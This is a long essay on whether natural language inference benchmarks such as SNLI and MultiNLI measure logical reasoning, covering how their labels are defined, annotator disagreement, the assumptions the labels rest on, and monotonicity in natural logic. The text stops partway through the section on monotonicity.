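# Does Natural Language Inference Test Logical Reasoning? What Sentence-Pair Entailment Measures and Where It Falls Short

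## The three-way entailment task and why it was taken as a test of reasoning

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment (RTE), is a classification task in natural language processing. A system receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It takes the premise as given and decides whether the hypothesis follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

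An item from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a large dataset from 2015, shows the format. The premise is a photo caption: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, print it with its three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment |
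| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction |

One woman and two men make three people. The caption gives no reason for the selling, so the family may or may not exist. Selling things normally means taking money for them. Getting all three right takes a little arithmetic and some knowledge of what words mean, so a system that did so across thousands of items understandably looked as if it were reasoning.

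### How a model earns a score

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model's label matches the gold label, which is the one the dataset counts as correct. With three labels in nearly equal numbers, random guessing gets about 33%. Always giving the most common label does slightly better. Gururangan and colleagues report that this majority-class baseline scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI, the corpus that followed it. A model with 70% accuracy still gets three pairs in ten wrong, but it is about twice as accurate as blind guessing. The same score on a yes-or-no test would be a smaller improvement over chance, which is 50% there.

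Models are trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, divided SNLI into 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs for tuning and 10,000 test pairs, with no caption appearing in more than one part. One of their classifiers, which used word and word-pair features, reached 99.7% accuracy on the training pairs but 78.2% on the test pairs. Much of the higher score came from memorization, which the separate test pairs revealed. The split does not control for the writers' habits, however, because the training and test pairs come from the same sources and the same kind of writer, so any such habit appears in both.

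From about 2018, most high scores came from fine-tuned models. Developers first train a network on large amounts of ordinary text (pretraining), then train it further on one dataset's labelled pairs (fine-tuning). For NLI, they join the premise and hypothesis into a single sequence. The network computes a score for each of the three labels, and training adjusts its parameters so that the gold label scores highest.

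A fine-tuned model's score reflects both the model and the examples used to fine-tune it. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, on different amounts of MultiNLI. On test pairs from familiar genres, it scored 61.8% with 500 training examples, 76.4% with 5,000, and 86.7% with the full set of about 393,000. Accuracy alone does not show whether the extra examples taught the model what the labels mean, how to draw the inferences, or what this dataset's hypotheses tend to look like.

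### Logical consequence

In the strict sense, a conclusion follows from some premises, or is a logical consequence of them, when it is true in every possible situation in which the premises are true. In *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, Poliak (2020) gives the linguists' version of this definition, which uses "models" (formal stand-ins for ways the world could be) instead of situations, and notes that recognizing textual entailment (RTE) uses a fuzzier notion.

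The definition yields all three labels. Take every possible situation in which the premise *P* is true, and look at the hypothesis *H*:

- *H* is true in all of them: *P* entails *H*.
- *H* is true in none of them: *P* contradicts *H*.
- *H* is true in some and false in others: the pair is neutral.

As long as *P* could be true at all, exactly one of these holds, so on the strict reading every such pair has one correct label. (If *P* is impossible there are no situations to look at, and *P* both entails and contradicts everything. Photo captions rarely raise the problem.)

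By the strict definition, the bamboo sticks pair is neutral. The woman could be standing on the ground beside the dock and talking up to two men on it. The premise would then be true, under one natural reading, with only two people on the dock. The gold label is entailment because the dataset uses a looser standard, roughly what a sensible reader would accept.

Even inferences that meet the strict standard can hold for two different reasons. "Ann is tall and thin" entails "Ann is tall" because of its form. The inference works with any other name and any other pair of adjectives because it depends only on the word "and", so a person who had never learned what "thin" means could draw it. "Tom is a bachelor" entails "Tom is unmarried" because of what "bachelor" means, and the inference fails if "bachelor" is replaced with "plumber". It is just as certain as the one about Ann, but it tests vocabulary.

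Some conclusions labeled as entailments are only likely. Bowman and colleagues discuss an SNLI pair in which a race car driver leaps from a burning car in the premise and escapes danger in the hypothesis. The gold label is entailment, although the driver could leap into the path of another car. The label depends on knowledge of how such events usually go, which logic alone cannot supply.

A claim about *logical* reasoning applies most directly to the inference about Ann. It would also cover a longer argument that uses the fact about bachelors as a step. It has little to do with the racing driver, except that a good reasoner should notice that the conclusion is uncertain. An NLI test set contains all three kinds of inference, and every correct label counts equally toward accuracy.

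### From FraCaS to MultiNLI

The first well-known test of this kind was a set of inference problems published in January 1996 by FraCaS (short for "Framework for Computational Semantics"), a European project of specialists in meaning. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Using the Framework* that the problems were meant to evaluate the "inferential competence" of both language systems and semantic theories, but they did not build a system to test on them. They observed that separating inferences that hold for structural reasons from those that hold for lexical reasons was difficult, and needed a better understanding of word meaning than the field had.

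MacCartney's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* later put the problems into machine-readable form and turned each question into a declarative hypothesis. The set has 346 problems in nine groups, including quantifiers, plurals, comparatives and temporal reference. The answers are mostly "yes", "no" or "don't know", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. Many problems come in near-identical versions that differ in one logical word. For example, if some delegates finished the survey on time, then some delegates finished the survey. But if no delegate finished the report on time, it does not follow that no delegate finished the report, since somebody may have finished it late. A system that has learned only that "on time" can be dropped would get the first problem right and the second wrong.

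Of the 346 problems, 154 have two or more premises. One problem states that every European has the right to live in Europe, that every European is a person, and that every person with that right can travel freely within Europe. The reader has to combine these premises to conclude that every European can travel freely within Europe. Problems with several premises do not always require several steps of inference, and MacCartney marks some in which the second premise is irrelevant. The later datasets that made NLI famous use only a single premise, nearly always one sentence long.

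The RTE challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, had a more practical aim. Their organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, wanted a common test for systems built for different jobs. They took the pairs for the first round from seven existing tasks, including question answering, information retrieval and machine translation. In one pair from the series, the premise is that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the hypothesis that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults there is labelled as entailed. In another, the premise describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany. The hypothesis that he is a Wimbledon champion is true but does not follow from the premise, so the gold label is "not entailed". The early rounds had only these two labels; AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) date the three-way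 version to 2008.

FraCaS and the RTE sets were small. According to Bowman and colleagues, each RTE round had fewer than a thousand examples, too few to train a neural network. To fix this, they built SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs and was about a hundred times larger than any comparable dataset. The premises are captions that people had written for photographs on Flickr. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses.

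Each worker saw a caption without its photo and was told to use only the caption and "what you know about the world". The worker then wrote one new caption that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the sample answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Because every worker wrote one caption of each kind, the labels were balanced. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the test pairs, four more workers chose a label, and the gold label was the one that at least three of the five people agreed on.

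This was a cheap way to get half a million human-written items, and letting workers use world knowledge kept the task natural. It also meant that the workers were not applying the definition of logical consequence, and that they fell into habits of phrasing that later turned out to reveal the labels.

Captions describe what is visible at one moment, so words such as "yesterday", "know" and "should" hardly matter in them. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017; formally published in 2018) therefore introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MultiNLI. It has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The method was nearly the same as for SNLI. Workers read a line of text and wrote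 three sentences about the situation or event, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect.

Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data, so MultiNLI has two test sets, "matched" for the genres seen in training and "mismatched" for the others. A model that had scored 86.7% on SNLI, close to the best result at the time, scored about 72% on both sets when Williams and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI, so the new corpus was clearly harder. The similar scores on the two sets suggest that what the model had learned did not depend much on genre, although workers following the same instructions wrote the hypotheses for both.

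### Why entailment stood in for understanding

The case for NLI as a general test is that many questions about what a text means can be restated as questions about what follows from it. Bowman and colleagues claimed this of "nearly all questions about meaningfulness in language". For example, two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other, and a passage supports an answer to a question if it entails that answer. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, the paper on the first RTE round, applied the same idea to practical systems. A sentence is redundant in a summary if the other sentences entail it, and a correct translation and a reference translation should entail each other.

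Williams and colleagues also argued that NLI is a convenient test of understanding because the system only has to output one of three labels. A translation system has to understand the source sentence and also produce a fluent new one, so a bad translation may come from a failure at either task. In NLI, they argued, the only hard part is working out what the sentences mean, which includes handling quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity and pronoun reference. A low score would therefore point to a failure of understanding.

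I think the weakness in treating entailment as a test of reasoning is easiest to see in a remark by Annie Zaenen and colleagues, which Poliak quotes. They wrote in 2005 that a system unable to cope with textual inferences cannot claim to understand language.

According to that remark, coping with inferences is necessary for understanding. The remark does not support reading a high NLI score as proof of understanding, because that would require coping with inferences to be sufficient.

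Descriptions of the task also shifted from understanding to reasoning. Bowman and colleagues and Williams and colleagues presented their corpora mainly as tests of how well a model represents the meaning of sentences. Surveys describe the task more broadly. Poliak treats RTE as a way to evaluate "reasoning capabilities", and AL Jallad and colleagues describe NLI as covering everything from syntactic ambiguity to high-level reasoning. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) were more careful in *Natural Language Inference in Context*, accepting NLI as a proxy for general understanding but holding that sentence-level datasets fall short for reasoning over long texts.

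NLI scores rose quickly. The Stanford NLP Group's web page for SNLI, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, lists published test results that climb from 78.2% in 2015 to 93.1% in 2021. Laboratories also competed on GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding tasks, four of which were NLI tasks, including MultiNLI. In 2020, Liu and colleagues listed a MultiNLI accuracy of 92.0% for T5-11B, a large pretrained model from Google, compared with 92.8% for people.

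The comparison between those two scores was never very exact. Nangia and Bowman measured human accuracy at 92.0% on the matched set and 92.8% on the mismatched set, and Liu and colleagues do not state which set the model's 92.0% refers to. The human scores are for the majority vote of five crowd workers, who had practised on 20 examples, on a sample of at most 500 pairs. With a sample of that size, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the gap between model and people. *Human vs. Muppet* calls its own estimate conservative, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more generally that human baselines of this sort are unreliable. Still, fine-tuned models had come to agree with the gold labels on these pairs about as often as briefly trained people did.

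### The inference under test

Many readers went further and concluded that a model with a high NLI score can reason logically. This conclusion depends on five assumptions. If any of them is false, the score no longer supports the conclusion, though the model may still be able to reason.

1. **The labels record logical consequence.** If "entailment" marks whatever annotators found very likely, a model can earn the point by judging what is likely.
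2. **The items need reasoning.** Going from "dogs" to "animals" takes vocabulary and very little else.
3. **Cues cannot predict the labels.** If certain words in the hypothesis go with certain labels, a system can score well without comparing the two sentences.
4. **The models do not rely on cues.** A dataset may contain a shortcut that a particular model does not take, so this needs evidence about the models as well as about the data.
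5. **The skill carries over to longer texts.** Reasoning usually means combining facts that are spread over a passage, and a premise of one sentence gives little opportunity for that.

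## What the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction mean

In the first RTE challenge, a premise p entails a hypothesis h if "typically, a human reading p would infer that h is most likely ...". The organisers did not ask annotators to judge logical consequence. Their definition assumes a reader with an ordinary understanding of language and ordinary background knowledge. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts that the organisers called the definition immature and expected to refine it, but most later work has relied on it or on something close to it.

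Whether one sentence logically follows from another doesn't depend on anybody noticing. The RTE definition depends on what readers infer, so it admits many inferences that logic excludes. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of inferring "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris". Any reader who knows where Paris is will accept the inference, but it fails the strict test because Paris could have belonged to another country. The paper also discusses a report that most of the passengers in a crash survived. Readers infer that some died, because a writer who knew that everybody had survived would have said so, even though "most" is strictly compatible with "all".

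The RTE definition also excludes some logical entailments. Suppose the premise is a set of mathematical axioms and the hypothesis is a deep theorem that follows from them. The theorem is true whenever the axioms are, but a typical reader would not infer it, so Korman and colleagues conclude that the pair is not a textual entailment. A conclusion that takes a long proof to reach is a good test of logical ability, but the definition excludes it because it is hard, so a perfect logician who labeled the pair an entailment would be marked wrong.

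Taken literally, the definition also implies that "Lions are dangerous" entails "I am reading something right now", because somebody who reads the first sentence would infer that the second is true, even though the first gives no support for it. Korman and colleagues therefore propose that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader "would be justified in inferring" what the hypothesis expresses from what the text expresses. This wording allows for the possibility that most readers are wrong.

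Even the repaired relation differs from logical consequence in two ways that affect longer arguments. First, it is nonmonotonic: extra information can cancel a conclusion, whereas a logically valid conclusion still follows when premises are added. For example, a reader can infer that the racing driver who leaps from a burning car has escaped danger, but not if the text adds that another car was coming. Second, textual entailment is nontransitive, so one text may entail a second and the second a third without the first entailing the third. A chain of logically valid steps is valid at any length, but if each step holds only nine times in ten, given the steps before it, five steps in a row hold about 59% of the time.

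### The dispute of 2005 and 2006

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the looseness almost at once. In 2005 they argued that the task should state how much world knowledge an inference may use, and that annotators should record what kind of inference each pair contains. They wanted to separate entailment from two kinds of implicature, which is what a speaker conveys beyond what the sentence strictly states. A conventional implicature comes with a particular word. In "Even Ann passed", the word "even" conveys that Ann was unlikely to pass. A conversational implicature depends on what a cooperative speaker would have said, as with the passengers in the crash. A speaker can take back a conversational implicature without contradiction ("most survived, in fact all of them did"), but can't do this with an entailment.

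Christopher Manning of Stanford took the opposite view in 2006. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, he argued that annotation should be natural for people without training, and that the field should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006) shows his motive, which was to build systems that match meanings more closely than keyword search does. It describes the task as drawing conclusions from any piece of text "as a human would", using whatever common-sense knowledge that takes. A system that fails to conclude that there are Algerians in France would be of little use to someone building a search engine. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied to Manning the same year.

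Neither side formally won the argument. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe it as a choice between a precise but perhaps impractical task and an organic but perhaps ill-defined one, and they observe that the field drifted towards the second. SNLI and MultiNLI follow Manning's approach, with short instructions and untrained workers. Both sides preferred the word "inference" to "entailment" because the task had moved away from what semanticists mean by entailment.

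The labels in a dataset built on ordinary judgments could still follow a stable logic. Workers might consistently apply a formal definition they had never seen, much as people follow grammar rules they cannot state.

### Three ways to read the labels

In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) looked for such a logic in SNLI. They set out three possible meanings for the labels, worked out what each implies about related pairs, and compared those implications with a trained model's behaviour.

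The simplest candidate is the material conditional, the "if … then" of introductory logic. *P* → *H* is false in exactly one case, when *P* is true and *H* is false. On this reading, entailment means that *P* → *H* is true, contradiction means that *P* → not-*H* is true, and neutral means that both are false. Now try to find a neutral pair:

- For *P* → *H* to be false, *P* must be true and *H* false.
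- For *P* → not-*H* to be false, *P* must be true and not-*H* false, so *H* must be true.

Under this reading, *H* would have to be both true and false for a pair to be neutral, so no pair could be. But about a third of SNLI's pairs are labeled neutral, so the reading can't be right.

The material reading also fails when *P* is false. Both conditionals are then true, so *P* entails and contradicts everything. Korman and colleagues illustrate this with "Oswego is the capital of New York", which is false and therefore materially implies that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Both defects arise because the truth of a material conditional depends only on the actual truth values of its parts.

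The strict conditional is logical consequence again, because it requires *P* → *H* to be true in every possible situation, not only the actual one. A neutral pair now needs one possible situation in which *P* is true and *H* is false, and another in which both are true. These can be different situations, so the two requirements no longer conflict. "A brown dog is running across the snowy ground" is neutral towards "A lab is in the snow" because some brown dogs are Labradors and some are not. Impossible premises are still a problem because they entail and contradict every hypothesis.

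The remaining reading adds to the strict conditional a requirement that the premise could be true, for both entailment and contradiction. Blanck and colleagues call this the existential import reading, after the traditional logicians' assumption that "all swans are white" implies that there are some swans. Under this reading, a pair with an impossible premise counts as neutral.

The strict and existential import readings differ in what they imply about a reversed pair. Suppose *P* contradicts *H*. On the strict reading, no situation makes both true, so *H* also contradicts *P*. With existential import, *H* contradicts *P* only if *H* is possible. However, existential import guarantees that *H* does not entail *P*, because that would require a possible situation in which both are true, and the contradiction rules this out. The strict reading does not guarantee this, because an impossible *H*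 would trivially entail *P*.

### Reversed and chained pairs

To test these implications, Blanck and colleagues needed pairs whose labels should depend on the labels of other pairs. They made some from SNLI, which has several hypotheses for each caption, by reversing existing pairs and by pairing two hypotheses written for the same caption. To build chains, they had large language models take a human-written SNLI hypothesis as a premise and write new hypotheses for it. A caption *a*, its hypothesis *b* and the generated sentence *c* form a chain, and the researchers check which label the model being tested gives to *a* and *c*.

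The model was a version of RoBERTa (a pretrained language model similar to BERT) trained on a mix of SNLI and pairs generated by DeepSeek-R1. Its macro-averaged F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels, was about 91 out of 100 on SNLI's own test pairs. The main results cover only new pairs whose source pairs the model had labelled correctly. Each row below uses about 2,400 to 3,100 pairs.

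| What the source pairs establish | New pair (premise, hypothesis) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* contradicts *b* | *b*, *a* | 0.4% | 20.1% | 79.5% |
| *a* entails *b* | *b*, *a* | 8.4% | 89.1% | 2.4% |
| *a* is neutral towards *b* | *b*, *a* | 12.8% | 78.5% | 8.7% |
| *a* entails *b*, *b* entails *c* | *a*, *c* | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| *a* entails *b*, *b* contradicts *c* | *a*, *c* | 0.7% | 1.0% | 98.3% |
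| *a* entails *b*, *b* contradicts *c* | *c*, *a* | 0.1% | 25.5% | 74.3% |
| *a* is neutral towards *b*, *a* contradicts *c* | *b*, *c* | 0.8% | 14.9% | 84.3% |

Much of this matches ordinary logic. If one sentence entails a second and the second entails a third, the first entails the third. A sentence that contradicts something a caption entails also contradicts the caption. Swapping the premise and hypothesis of an entailment pair mostly makes it neutral, as it should when the original hypothesis is vaguer than the premise. For example, a dog on snowy ground is outside, but a dog that is outside need not be on snow.

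Blanck and colleagues take the reversed contradictions as the main evidence for existential import. The strict reading requires a contradiction every time, and the model predicted one in 79.5% of cases. Existential import requires only that the reversed pair is not an entailment, and 99.6% of the predictions met that condition. For reversed chains, the corresponding figures are 74.3% and 99.9%. Apart from these two patterns, the lowest rates of agreement with the strict reading are 88.3% and 91.3%, both for patterns that are valid only on that reading. However, another such pattern reached 99.5%, which counts against existential import.

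They conclude that existential import fits the model better, but that the experiment cannot yet fully separate the two readings. They also inspected 50 of the reversed contradictions that the model had labeled neutral. In 25 of them, the new premise had "the man" or a similar phrase where the new hypothesis had "a man", so the hypothesis could be about somebody else. In seven, the pair could pass as neutral in both directions. These oddities of the data have little to do with which logic the labels follow. The figure of 79.5% also depends on the training data; it was 87.3% when the researchers used pairs generated by Llama 3.3 instead.

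Two further facts weaken the comparison. "Not an entailment" is easier to satisfy than "contradiction" because two of the three labels satisfy it, so random guessing would succeed two times in three. Any prediction that satisfies the strict reading here also satisfies existential import. More importantly, the two readings give the same labels whenever both sentences could be true. If a caption contradicts "A dog is asleep", then "A dog is asleep" contradicts the caption on either reading, unless it is impossible for a dog to be asleep. Hypotheses about photographs are hardly ever impossible. The 20.1% of answers that were neutral are therefore a problem for both readings, even though existential import technically allows them.

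Blanck and colleagues also noticed that when a hypothesis from a source pair was reused as a hypothesis, the model leaned towards its original label (last row of the table). An example from their instructions to the language models shows why this is suspicious. The caption about the running brown dog has "A lab is in the snow" as its neutral hypothesis and "A dog is asleep" as its contradiction. These two hypotheses don't contradict each other, since a Labrador in the snow may be asleep. In pairs built this way, the model still answered "contradiction" 84.3% of the time. A model that judged the hypothesis partly on its own would behave like this.

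Two of the researchers labelled 100 new items by hand without seeing the expected labels. For five of the 20 items that ran from *a* through *b* to *c*, they agreed on a label that no consistent chain would allow. In one, the chain should have led from a man getting his feet wet in front of a wall to "There's a man outdoors", but both chose neutral. Some of these mismatches may come from generated pairs whose intended label was already wrong, as it was in four of 20 generated items they checked. Still, we would expect such mismatches if the labels record what is likely and small doubts add up along the chain, though 20 items give no more than a hint of this.

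### One photograph, one event

The trouble with "the man" and "a man" comes from SNLI's explicit assumption that both sentences in a pair describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss the premise that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the hypothesis that a boat sank in the Atlantic. Logically the pair is neutral, because the sentences could be about two different boats. If they describe the same event, the pair is a contradiction, because one boat cannot sink in two oceans at once.

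The designers saw problems with either policy. If the two sentences may describe different events, almost nothing counts as a contradiction except sweeping statements such as "no boat has ever sunk", but if they must describe the same event, sentences on unrelated subjects contradict one another. SNLI uses the second policy, and the photographs make it workable, because a worker who has to write a caption that is definitely false of a photo will naturally think of one scene. In another example item that Blanck and colleagues used, two teams play lacrosse on a field and the contradictory hypothesis is "Swimmers race to the finish", which is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same photo.

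The assumption effectively adds an unstated premise to every item, that the two sentences describe the same thing. With this premise, many of SNLI's contradiction labels follow logically. Without it, a system could reason correctly, label the boats example neutral, and be marked wrong.

It is harder to settle how far the assumption reaches. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a set of 9,927 pairs derived from picture captions. Annotators had judged every pair in both directions, and they marked many pairs as contradictions in only one. The main cause was the indefinite article. The annotators had no guideline for deciding whether "a man" in the second sentence, for example, was the man in the first.

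Kalouli and colleagues had ruled in earlier work that the two sentences are about the same event and the same people, whether the articles are "a" or "the". They still had to decide some cases individually. They labeled "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" a contradiction, because the verb is the same and the subjects exclude each other. They labeled "A woman is walking" and "A woman is dancing" neutral, because people walk during some dances. They labeled "The man is fasting" and "The man is eating" a contradiction. None of these labels follows from the meanings of the words alone, and another team could reasonably have labeled the first pair differently.

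A related assumption is that the caption mentions everything important. Blanck and colleagues suspect that SNLI also depends on this assumption, but they leave the question for future work. In their hand-checked sample, a language model had to write a contradiction for "People near a lot of reading materials" and produced "People are playing video games". Both annotators labeled the pair neutral. It is a contradiction only if the caption would have mentioned video games had people been playing them.

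Both assumptions are fairly natural for captions. They become doubtful when the premise and hypothesis come from different documents, which is the situation the RefNLI benchmark was designed to test.

### Why people choose different labels

If reasonable people can answer these questions differently, annotators will disagree. For a long time, researchers treated this disagreement as noise. They assumed that each pair has one correct label, which individual annotators sometimes miss but a vote among enough of them recovers. SNLI's gold labels, which require three of five votes, rest on this assumption.

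Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the assumption by collecting many more judgments. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 people about each pair. The raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

Ratings should form a single peak if raters make random mistakes around one correct answer, and two peaks if they split into two groups with different interpretations. For each pair, the researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. The extra curves improved the predictions, so they were not accidents of the sample. In 20% of the pairs, a second group of raters carried more than a fifth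 of the weight in the mixture. Most of the remaining pairs had a single peak, so the idea of one correct answer still holds for the majority of items.

In the disputed pairs, raters disagreed over real questions of meaning, such as whether swatting something has to be forceful and whether "he confessed that he did it" commits the speaker to his having done it. Collecting more votes can measure such a disagreement more precisely but cannot resolve it.

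The new ratings also disagreed fairly often with the old gold labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski divided the slider into three equal bands, one for each label, and took the majority label for each pair. It matched the original label for 79% of the SNLI pairs and about 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. Part of the mismatch must come from the change of format, since nobody knows where on a slider "neutral" ends.

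The researchers tested whether people disagree only because a single sentence tells them too little and each person fills in the rest differently. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word to make a hypothesis, and showed raters either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph with the hypothesis. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one item, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boats on a particular canal, they split into a group near "contradiction" and a smaller one near "neutral". Fatigue could explain the higher variance, since longer texts are more tiring to judge, but it less easily explains why raters split into groups. That split was more marked for sentences and paragraphs than for single words, though no worse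 for paragraphs than for sentences. Giving a benchmark longer premises therefore won't necessarily make its labels clearer.

ChaosNLI, a dataset published by Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal in 2020, extended the approach to more than 4,000 pairs with 100 labels each. The pairs came from SNLI, MultiNLI and a third dataset, in which the task is to choose the better explanation of two observations. Kalouli and colleagues report that the majority label from 100 annotators differed from the original majority label from five in about 30% of the SNLI examples. That figure does not apply to SNLI as a whole, because Nie and his co-authors chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators agreed, and a few different votes could easily change the majority. The data are most useful for showing that 100 people remain as divided as five on some of these pairs.

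To learn how annotators who disagreed were reasoning, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied two sets of MultiNLI pairs for which annotators had written explanations of their labels. They sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning. Six types relied on the text, for example on word meaning or on the premise not mentioning something, and two relied on knowledge of the world.

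Individual annotators had strong habits. In one dataset, where the same four people annotated every item, one chose "neutral" nearly 60% of the time and another 44%. In the other dataset, one annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. A gold label therefore depends partly on which annotators were available. The study followed four annotators in each dataset, so it shows that such habits exist but not how common they are.

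Hong and colleagues also found people who gave different labels for much the same reason. Two annotators might both write that the premise does not mention something, but one chooses "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They understand the sentences the same way but disagree about whether leaving something out of a caption counts as denying it, which depends on how complete the caption is meant to be. Clearer instructions about what the labels mean might remove this disagreement, but they would not settle one about the sentences themselves, such as how forceful a swat has to be.

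### Majority opinion and validity

A more basic limitation of voting is that even a unanimous vote does not make an argument valid. Suppose a text states that the street is wet whenever it rains, and that the street is wet now. Many people would conclude that it has rained, but this does not follow, because a burst pipe could have wet the street instead. A model trained to agree with these annotators would learn the fallacy, and its answer would be scored as correct.

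Defenders of the looser task can answer that it was never meant to test validity. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe its aim as reproducing the inferences a person would make when hearing or reading language in daily life. People do infer from "most survived" that some died, and a system that misses this interprets the report incorrectly. How ordinary readers draw such conclusions is a legitimate subject of study that logic textbooks do not cover.

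This is a good defence of the datasets, but it means giving up the claim that high scores show logical reasoning. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results make even the more modest aim harder to state, because there is often no single inference that "a person" would make. They recommend that models predict the whole spread of human answers. The BERT models they tested had learned from single labels, and the probabilities these models gave to the three labels matched that spread poorly.

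Kalouli and colleagues object that a spread of answers does not distinguish annotators' uncertainty from differences in how they use words. If half the annotators choose entailment for "The man is painting" and "The man is drawing", each of them could be half sure, or some could be using the words strictly while others use them as people do in conversation. The researchers think annotators can apply either logic or common sense, but must pick one to give a single label, which does not record their choice.

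One proposal is to record both a logical label and a common-sense label for each pair. An annotator gives the first as a judge or a logician would and the second as a "person on the street" would, and may leave either out. The logical label should be the same for everybody, while the common-sense label may vary from person to person. For example, the pair with the premise "A group of people is on a beach" and the hypothesis "A group of people is near the sea" is neutral by logic, because lakes also have beaches, but an entailment by common sense.

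The researchers applied the scheme to SICK. They kept the existing label for both standards where five rule-based inference programs and the original annotators agreed enough. Three members of the team labelled the remaining 3,138 harder pairs by hand. The two standards produced different labels for 307 of these, about 10%. As expected, the logical standard gave more neutrals than the common-sense standard (802 against 625) and fewer entailments (1,063 against 1,218).

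The 307 pairs are only 3% of the corpus, so the choice of standard rarely changes the answer on simple captions. The share could be larger in other datasets. Names, tense and words such as "might", which all help make everyday text hard to judge, were removed from SICK's captions.

The logical label still requires judgment under this proposal. On the pairs labelled by hand, agreement about it reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.635, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but low for a label that is supposed to leave no room for opinion. Kalouli and colleagues also count people walking on a beach and people sitting on it as a logical contradiction, which holds only if they are the same people at the same moment. Their "logical" label therefore combines a strict reading of the words with the assumption that both sentences describe the same event.

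The changes still affect scores. RoBERTa, trained on the original SICK labels, matched 90.5% of the original test labels but only 83.9% of the new logical ones. It matched a similar share of the new common-sense labels, 84.2%, because most of the drop comes from pairs that the team relabelled under both standards, in particular about 700 that the original annotators had called neutral and the team called contradictions. On the 149 test pairs where the two standards differ, the model matched the common-sense label 48.4% of the time and the logical label 36.2%.

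## Which inferences a pair of sentences contains

Many items in the large NLI datasets depend on small edits to the premise. SNLI's instructions show the usual kinds in their sample answers for the caption about two dogs running through a field. The entailment, "There are animals outdoors", replaces "dogs" and "field" with more general words and leaves out the running. The neutral sentence adds an age and a purpose (puppies running to catch a stick), and the contradiction gives an activity that rules out running (sitting on a couch).

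MultiNLI's sentences are more varied, but many of its pairs work in much the same way. In one example from *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020), a speaker says that it has stayed cold "for the entire week", which entails that it has been cold "for the whole week". In another, some travelers add Molokai and Lanai to their itineraries, which contradicts the hypothesis that no one decides to go there.

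To label such a pair, a reader finds where the two sentences differ and judges the difference. If there are several differences, as in the pair about the animals outdoors, the reader can check them separately and in any order. Unlike a multi-step question, the task doesn't require the reader to draw an intermediate conclusion and reason from it.

### Natural logic and monotonicity

Natural logic draws inferences from the wording of sentences, without first translating them into formal logic. Its central idea is monotonicity, which concerns whether replacing a word with a more general or more specific one keeps a sentence true.

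"Some dogs run" entails "Some animals run". The first sentence means that at least one dog runs, and every dog is an animal, so at least one animal runs. But "No dogs run" does not entail "No animals run", because a horse might be running even if no dog is. With "no", the inference goes the other way, from "No animals run" to "No dogs run".

The position of "dogs" after "some" is upward monotone, which means that a more general word preserves truth there. After "no" the position is downward monotone, and only a more specific word preserves truth. The verb has a direction too, and each quantifier has its own pattern:

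| Sentence | The noun can become | The verb can become |
|---|---|---|
| Some dogs run | more general | more general |
| No dogs run | more specific | more specific |
| Every dog runs | more specific | more general |
| Exactly two dogs run | neither | neither |

For example, "Every dog runs" entails "Every brown dog moves".

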